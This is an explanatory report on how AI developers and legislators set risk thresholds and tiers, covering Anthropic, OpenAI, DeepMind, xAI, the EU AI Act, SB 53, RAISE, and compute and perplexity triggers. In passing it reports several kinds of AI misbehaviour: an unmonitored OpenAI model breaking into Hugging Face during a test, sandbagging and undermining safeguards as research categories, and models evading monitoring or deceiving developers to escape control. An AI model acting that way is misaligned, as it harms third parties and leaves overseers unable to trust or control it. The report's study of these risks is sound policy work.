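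| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research and test models' alignment systematically. |

Anthropic calls these "capability or usage" thresholds because a model can cross one when only its use changes. A model that only answers customers' questions has little opportunity for the kind of sabotage Anthropic has in mind. If Anthropic then lets the same model write the code that trains its successor, it may cross the threshold for misaligned systems, although the model itself has not changed. Tests of the model alone could not detect this, so someone has to look at what the staff have connected it to, as an engineer does when drawing a control structure in STPA.

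The policy has also become less specific about safeguards, because Anthropic found that listing the controls for future models in advance was too rigid. For each threshold, it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that using or stealing the model will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has separate plans for itself and no longer promises to meet the recommendations alone, because it fears that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. It still commits to delaying its most capable models if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet make the case for safety, or if all of them have strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

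### The arithmetic of automated research

The threshold for automated research is the easiest to put in numbers and has given Anthropic the most trouble. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's illustration, a developer ordinarily triples its computing power in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. The effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9, equivalent to using nine times the computing power with the old algorithms. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so the developer would need an effective scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18.

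If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers would have to work more than three times as fast to achieve this, because they also need computing power for experiments and AI doesn't give them more of it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would require nine times as much work from researchers. Cotra, who works at METR, estimates that it would take between four and nine times as much at first, and perhaps ten times once the easier ideas have gone. In the simple model, doubling researchers' output would raise the year's scale-up from 9-fold to about 14-fold.

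That gap explains one of Anthropic's revisions. The company has changed the wording four times since it introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024:

- In March 2025 it separated the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher from the ability to accelerate progress dramatically.
- In February 2026 it described the acceleration as fitting two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
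- In April 2026, after readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, it specified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities.
- In July 2026 it ruled out cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing down.

The July change excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose good ideas have become so scarce that progress without AI would fall to 3-fold a year, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because one year with it brings as much progress as two years without it (3 × 3 = 9). But the total is no faster than before, and Anthropic sees no strong reason to expect it to accelerate. Anthropic intends the threshold to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". It therefore compares progress with both the rate it would expect without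 significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

Frequent revision of thresholds invites suspicion. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, expects them to modify a threshold or find another way around it if a model crosses it and seems harmless. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also expects them to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below the threshold. The demoted autonomy threshold fits the suspicion, but the automated-research threshold fits it less well, because Anthropic made the test stricter in July and four months later announced that it had met the test anyway.

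*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement Anthropic made in a securities filing on 10 November. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The policy allows this because Anthropic can act on a doubling it either observes or expects. Zinner points out that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished.

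The evidence from before the announcement was close to the threshold. In August Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated from the unredacted figures that it was 1.97. With a baseline of 9-fold a year, that would be a 76-fold scale-up, against a threshold of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The threshold is an early warning, so models can cross it while the catastrophic risk from them is still low.

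METR's later estimate, for October, was again about double the earlier rate, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On the same ninefold baseline, that range means a 17-fold to 729-fold scale-up in a year. Outsiders can't narrow the range much, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence to avoid helping other developers.

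### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three areas in the current version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, and sets two thresholds in each. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | It gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full engineering of a biological threat without human intervention when connected to equipment. |
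| Cybersecurity | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. |
| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. | It fully automates AI research. |

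Models that reach the High threshold need safeguards before deployment, and those that reach Critical also need them during development, but the required safeguards depend on the threat. A High model in biology needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A High model in cybersecurity needs these too, as well as safeguards against its own misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI, because a model that can break into other people's systems might be able to escape OpenAI's own. A High model in self-improvement needs only stronger security.

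When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not yet worked out which safeguards would be sufficient at the Critical level, so it committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified them. This became a practical problem in 2026, when Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

The Critical level for self-improvement also shows how much the companies' thresholds can differ. One sign of reaching it is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. This is five times the 2024 rate, while Anthropic's threshold is double the ordinary rate. If both companies started from 9-fold progress a year, Anthropic's threshold would be 81-fold (9²) and OpenAI's would be about 59,000-fold (9⁵). The comparison is rough because the companies measure progress differently, but a trend that puts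 Anthropic over its threshold could leave OpenAI far below Critical.

### How OpenAI chooses what to track

Before OpenAI sets any threshold, it decides whether a risk belongs in the framework. To qualify for full tracking, a risk has to pass five tests, and each excludes something:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. A general fear that AI will ruin society fails until someone explains how.
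- **Measurable.** There must be evaluations that closely track the potential for harm, or a way to build them. A danger that only becomes visible after years of use would fail.
- **Severe.** The harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The car crash in the chat assistant example fails, and would still fail if it happened to a hundred users.
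- **Net new.** The same outcome must have been out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost. An ordinary scam email fails, but an old kind of attack passes if AI makes it possible for far less money.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People must feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it once it has begun. If students slowly lose the ability to write, schools have time to respond, so this fails.

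The severity test is much stricter than the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is enough. The measurability test depends instead on the state of the science, so a risk can fail it and still be as grave as any of the others.

Some risks don't meet OpenAI's criteria for setting capability thresholds. OpenAI places some of these in research categories, where it works on threat models and tests instead. They include long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological threats, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) and undermining safeguards. These risks can still affect a deployment decision. If a model is at the High level in biology and can also undermine its safeguards, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards will still work.

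### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company considered the framework out of date for the systems it was building, since most of it dated from December 2023. Astra was close to the Critical threshold, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

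OpenAI had not monitored that model, because it had underestimated what the model could do. When a company chooses safeguards according to estimated capability, an estimate that is too low leads to safeguards that are too weak. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory when it trains its more capable models by reinforcement learning. The monitoring uses about 20% more computing power and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

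OpenAI still used its Preparedness Framework to classify Astra on 1 September. At the end of that month, it was working on a framework to codify its new practices for safety in training. It does not appear to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework by early December.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. It also described an exploratory approach to models that might use their reasoning to evade human control. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold set below each critical level to leave a safety margin. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks,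 but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

Once a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind requires a safety case before general release. For advanced levels of AI research capability, the September version extended this requirement to large-scale internal use. But the threshold for accelerating research was AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, without a numerical definition of "substantially". If the threshold were twice the historical rate, an evaluator could still argue about a measurement of 1.97 times, but it is harder to judge whether 1.5 times is "substantial".

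xAI, which makes the Grok models, went further than the others in fixing numbers in advance. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 it set two limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe.

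Anyone with the test results can check whether a model meets these limits, and the company can't easily claim that a failing model passed. But the limits may be a poor measure of the danger. If a model answers 1 restricted question in 20 and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 phrasings of a question has a 64% chance of getting an answer. A model that was dishonest in 49% of the MASK cases would pass. Both limits measure how a model tends to behave with its safeguards in place, not whether it knows enough to help build a weapon, which the other companies assess first.

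### The case for starting with capabilities

The main advantage of capability thresholds is that a company can write the rule before it has the model. Once a model is finished and customers are waiting, people find it easy to interpret the evidence favourably. A threshold written a year earlier makes this harder, because staff, journalists and regulators can compare the company's decision with its promise. This works best if the whole rule is specific, but companies are often specific about the capability and vague about the rest. Anthropic says it cannot yet give much advance detail about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or what safeguards the model will then need. OpenAI had no safeguards to specify for models that reach its Critical threshold.

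Thresholds also give companies time to prepare. Anthropic counts its policy's effect as a "forcing function" among the policy's successes, and the dates support this self-assessment. In October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards, which included classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. It began using the safeguards seven months later. A hazard analysis of the model it was selling in 2024 would have given it less reason to build them, because that model did not need them.

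Another argument for thresholds is that they make companies easier to compare. A government can ask every developer whether its model helps novices make biological weapons, but it would struggle to compare hazard lists for a hospital agent and a coding tool. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, the companies' thresholds differ in their baselines and in the risks they cover. OpenAI measures help with weapons against the tools of 2021, while Anthropic measures help with new weapons against the best AI models of 2023, a higher baseline. OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattack, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added its level for harmful manipulation.

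Thresholds also direct attention to the gravest harms. Hong and colleagues' language model produced more than a thousand hazards for an application that recommends hiking trails. A team working through such a list could spend months on poor recommendations instead of testing whether a model makes a pandemic more likely. For a company with a few biosecurity experts and a new model every few months, this may be the strongest reason to start with capabilities. This approach depends on someone else handling the smaller harms. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge this and address other risks through separate safety work and usage policies.

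### The chat assistant again

Suppose the company with 20 million users puts its updated model through this procedure. Its evaluators ask whether the model could help a novice produce a pathogen, whether it could break into well-defended systems and how much it speeds up the company's own research. These questions matter, and the hazard analysis asked none of them. If the model is below every threshold, the release manager can ship it. If it reaches the High level in biology, the company first adds classifiers for dangerous requests, tests them against jailbreaks and tightens security around the model. But nobody has asked whether the model encourages a user with bipolar disorder to stop taking his medicine, whether it copies private details from memory into forms on shopping sites, or how many days a complaint takes to reach someone who can stop the rollout. Adopting Anthropic's usage threshold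 would not add these questions. The company would also ask how much it relies on the model and what it lets the model control, but only because of the risk of catastrophic sabotage.

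## Tiers set by law and by general measures of a model

A company that writes its own thresholds can study its models and revise a threshold that fits badly. A legislature has to write one rule that covers companies whose systems it has never seen and that a court can apply. Legislators have mostly sorted AI by what people use a system for, or by how much computing power went into training the model behind it. The two methods can give very different results. A program for ranking job applicants could be trained on a laptop, and a large employer might use it to decide who gets an interview. A language model trained with enormous computing power may have no particular use until a customer finds one.

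The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both approaches, with one set of tiers for applications and another for general-purpose models. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products.

### The EU's tiers

| Tier | What falls into it | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Uses such as social scoring, or reading employees' emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use AI for these purposes. | 2 February 2025 |
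| High-risk uses (Article 6, Annex III) | Listed uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit, education and policing | The provider manages risks, tests and documents the system, and makes human oversight possible. | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Article 6, Annex I) | AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |
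| Transparency (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or its output. | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models (Article 53) | Models that can do a wide range of tasks | The provider documents the model, respects copyright and summarises the training data. | 2 August 2025 |
| Models with systemic risk (Articles 51 and 55) | The most capable general-purpose models | The provider also evaluates the model, reduces systemic risks, reports serious incidents and protects the model from theft. | 2 August 2025 |

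The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them, largely because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. As of December 2026, the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for models apply, but the high-risk duties, which are the most detailed part of the Act, do not. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

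An agent that sorts a hospital's email and books appointments would probably stay out of the high-risk tier, because Annex III does not list that use. If the hospital also let the agent decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, it would be high-risk, because Annex III lists emergency triage. In either case, an email with hidden instructions could lead the agent to leak patients' records.

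A provider can also argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents by type. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption, so a program that ranks job applicants stays in the tier.

The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if the use falls within the annex's eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as overall protection does not fall. Parliament and the Council would have to change the law to cover a dangerous use outside those eight areas.

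### What the high-risk tier then requires

Once a system is in the high-risk tier, its provider must list hazards first. Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must estimate those risks for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics it defined beforehand, and update the analysis with what it learns after the system is on the market.

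The provider of a program that ranks job applicants might find that applicants with career gaps get low scores, which would exclude many women returning from maternity leave. The provider might also foresee that busy recruiters will reject everyone below a certain score without reading the applications, even though the manual describes the score as an aid. To address the first problem, the provider could retrain the model and compare scores for applications that differ only in whether they show a gap. To address the second, it could replace the score with a short summary of each application, so recruiters have no number to use as a cutoff.

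The provider can choose its own method, such as FMEA or STPA. Like STPA, the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable residual risk. For most of the listed uses, the provider also checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. Article 9 covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. If an employer dismisses its recruiters and relies on the ranking alone, the provider cannot control much of the resulting risk, and the Act puts separate duties on the employer.

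The chat assistant with 20 million users does not require such an analysis. Advising people about their health and money in conversation is not by itself a listed use, so the main requirement for the assistant as an application is that it make clear it is an AI. Any requirement to look for wider risks would have to come from the size of its model.

### The EU's line at 10^25

Under the Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to establish directly, so under Article 51 a model is presumed to meet this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication).

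A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It bases this decision on factors such as benchmark results, the number of parameters and how many people use the model. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

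A provider in this tier has to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's Code of Practice describes a process for doing so. Compute therefore determines which companies have to look for severe risks, but not what they will find.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has no list of uses. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it is a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, that term covers a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or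 serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 contains measures of both size and harm, but only size and revenue determine who has to comply. If a small model could help to kill 60 people, its developer would have no obligations under this law. Anthropic has suggested using a similar measure of harm to decide whether to block a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the company's confidential draft for a federal law, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

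New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The governor signed the Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to match California's law more closely, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, contains neither provision. New York now uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

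The compute figure includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds to an existing model. New York also limits its definition of catastrophic risk to single incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

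A large developer's framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, what safeguards follow, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including a failure to follow the framework. This makes a company's own thresholds enforceable, but the company still chooses where to set them, and vague thresholds are harder to violate. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish a basic report on each model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but only large developers can be fined under the Act for failing to do so.

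RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York opened registration for large developers in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general is setting up a team to enforce the act. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

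A weakness in New York's law became apparent before the law took effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. Under New York's definition, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A break-in that hurt nobody would have to qualify in another way, for example because the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring and had materially increased catastrophic risk.

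### Working out a model's tier

Suppose a developer plans a model with 100 billion active parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that the model uses for each piece of text it processes. The developer will train it on 20 trillion tokens, meaning words or parts of words. For each parameter and token, training takes about six operations. Two of them produce the model's prediction, and four work out how to correct the parameter afterwards. The total is:

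6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The model's training compute is 20% above the EU's threshold and would have to be more than eight times as large to reach California's. The developer has to notify the Commission and assess systemic risks in the EU, but the model doesn't count as a frontier model in California or New York.

If the developer used 16 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, and the model would also fall below the EU's line, though its users might never notice the difference. Any threshold creates borderline cases like this, and legislators can accept them if most models on one side of the line are much more dangerous than most on the other. The calculation is also easy, and a developer can do it before the training run begins, when there is no model yet to test for capabilities.

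### Strong models below the line

Anthropic's recent disclosures make it doubtful that a line at 10^26 operations separates models in this way. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that. Public estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that many of the models used far less.

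Anthropic's figure can be compared directly with the one in the state laws because both include the training that follows pretraining, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of Anthropic's models from 2026 therefore seem to fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

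One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, so it would still have to publish a framework. But it would not have to send the state a report on each strong model below the threshold. A company that trained only models efficient enough to stay below the threshold could avoid the duties altogether, however capable those models were. This problem is smaller in the EU, because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it.

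The problem will get worse if legislators leave the thresholds unchanged. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient. The slowest, from the research group Epoch AI, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10^25, after two years. The fastest estimate is a fourfold gain each year, which would reduce the compute to a sixteenth over the same period and put the model below the EU's threshold as well.

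Outsiders' estimates of compute can also be far off. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations because of its cost to smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models for the year were at less than a tenth of that. A regulator would have the same difficulty unless it could inspect a developer's records.

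Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run the experiments that make later models more efficient. That is a reason to count a company's total computing power, or its yearly research spending, rather than the operations in a single training run. A company can also shrink one run much more easily than it can hide a research programme that costs billions.

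### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested measuring the result of training instead of the effort put into it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified milestone.

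To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model some text and records the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives about 2.3. The model's loss on the text is the average over all the tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

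OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

Perplexity avoids the main problem with compute, because a model that learns more from the same number of operations gets a lower loss. But it measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan illustrates the gap by comparing OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

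| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Tiers based on loss would have put those two models in the same class.

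Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing the training data or the format of the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is an evasion or an honest experiment.

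Kaplan also worries that if a limit kept developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out a related problem from Kaplan's post, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods and then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted.

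These objections count against using perplexity as the only limit, which Pachocki did not propose. He acknowledged that perplexity leaves out progress after pretraining and that companies' scores are hard to compare. Larsen and his co-authors think an outside body could make the scores comparable fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text. They support the proposal even in its simple form, since a delay that companies can partly evade may still be better than none. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

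Perplexity has another drawback for deployment decisions, which better testing can't fix. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A release manager who learned that a new model had reached 0.70 would know it was probably stronger than the last one, but not whether to add biological classifiers, protect the company's network or test how the model talks to people in a crisis.

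### Chemical plants and nuclear sites

Regulators have used simple measures of size to sort dangerous facilities for decades. In the United States, a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lists 137 hazardous chemicals, each with a threshold quantity. The threshold for chlorine, for example, is 1,500 pounds in a process. The rule also covers large quantities of flammable gases and liquids. It requires a company to analyse the hazards of a process only if the process reaches a threshold. The company must use HAZOP, FMEA, a fault tree or a similar method, and review the analysis at least every five years.

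OSHA's list works less well when the danger comes from a combination of chemicals. At a plant in Atchison, Kansas, in 2016, a driver delivering sulphuric acid connected the hose to a tank of sodium hypochlorite, the main ingredient of bleach. The mixture released a cloud containing chlorine, and more than 140 people sought medical attention. The list includes chlorine but neither of the chemicals that were mixed. A team that reviewed the delivery procedure step by step would have had a good chance of noticing that the driver could connect the hose to the wrong tank.

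The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, had already studied the problem in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002). It identified 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions between 1980 and mid-2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that the federal process safety rules did not cover.

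OSHA had chosen the reactive chemicals for its list mostly by how unstable each one is by itself, using ratings from a fire safety organisation. Only about 10% of the accidents involved chemicals with the two highest ratings. About 60% involved chemicals that the organisation had not rated or had rated as no special hazard. For more than 90% of the accidents, published literature already described the hazard. In most cases a company could have found the danger by searching for it, but often no federal process safety rule required this.

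The Board's figures do not measure how many accidents the list prevented, since those accidents never happened. The Board also studied only reactive accidents, which a list of single substances covers least well, so the share would probably be lower for leaks of toxic gas. Even so, the study is good evidence that a list can leave out a large part of a known danger. The Board recommended extending the rules to hazards that arise from combinations of chemicals and from process conditions, but OSHA had still not done so two decades later.

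A company can also comply with the list and concentrate on the wrong substance. A fertiliser business in West, Texas, had filed a federal risk plan for its ammonia. In 2013 its ammonium nitrate, which was not on the list that required the plan, exploded and killed 15 people.

The Seveso directive, the EU's rules for chemical sites, deals with some of these problems. It covers broad categories of dangerous substance as well as named ones, and has two tiers. A lower-tier site needs a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier site also has to write a safety report showing that it has identified the hazards and taken the necessary measures. The operator divides the amount of each related substance by its threshold for a tier and adds up the results. A total of 1 or more puts the site in that tier. For example, the lower-tier thresholds are 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia.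 A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below both, but it is still in the lower tier because 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1.

The operator also has to count dangerous substances that could foreseeably form if it lost control of a process. The directive is named after an Italian town where, in 1976, a runaway reaction released dioxin, which the plant was not meant to produce. The operator therefore has to consider what could go wrong before it can work out its tier.

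AI laws based on compute have no equivalent of the rule for adding substances together. A company could run ten models, each trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, as a single team of agents, and none would reach the threshold for the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could still designate one, but it would have to learn about the team and decide that the model itself posed a systemic risk.

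The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities partly by how much radioactive material they contain. Under its 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 was enough to put a facility in the lowest of three hazard categories, and 900 grams put it in the next. Facilities in any of the three need a documented safety analysis. The first classification is provisional because the amount alone can be misleading. Loose powder can spread through a building and into people's lungs, while the same amount in a strong sealed container may pose little danger. The department therefore lets its contractors revise the category after studying the material's form and how it could escape.

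### Why regulators keep triggers

Without a trigger, regulators would have to ask for a hazard analysis of every system or choose cases one by one. Rismani and colleagues needed about 33 hours to analyse one text-to-image product with one method. At that pace, analysing 10,000 products would take 330,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 200 people. Many of the products would change before those people finished, and most would pose little danger.

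A compute limit also lets a small company find out whether a law applies to it by multiplying three numbers. If the law covered "any system that could cause serious harm", the company might need a lawyer and a hazard analysis just to learn that it was exempt. A larger company could use the vague wording to argue that it was exempt too. The revenue test in California and New York addresses part of Sacks's objection, since a start-up that trains a very large model avoids the heaviest duties until its revenue passes $500 million. The drawback is that a small company with a dangerous model avoids them as well.

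Triggers can also leave room for the technology to change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, legislators do better to identify the main developers and make them disclose what they do than to mandate safeguards that will soon be out of date.

These are good reasons to use a trigger to decide who must carry out a full analysis, but they don't justify assuming that everything below it is safe. Developers below the trigger could answer a page of questions about what their system can access, what other systems it works with and who could get hurt, and only worrying answers would lead to a full analysis. This would take little work and cover part of the gap. The European Commission can already act on such answers, because it can designate a model of any size, but it has no routine way of getting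 them, since the duty to notify begins at 10^25 operations.

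## Risks that capability thresholds and tiers miss

More than half of the chemical accidents that the US Chemical Safety Board counted involved substances outside the federal safety rules. Nobody has made a similar count for AI, but several incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how a model can cause harm that its capability level or legal tier gave no reason to expect.

A missed harm is an argument against starting with capabilities when a company could have followed a well-chosen set of thresholds exactly and still missed the danger. If the company instead failed to follow its own policy, it needed to carry the policy out better, and if the policy left out a domain, one more threshold might have been enough.

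### Harm from what a model tends to do

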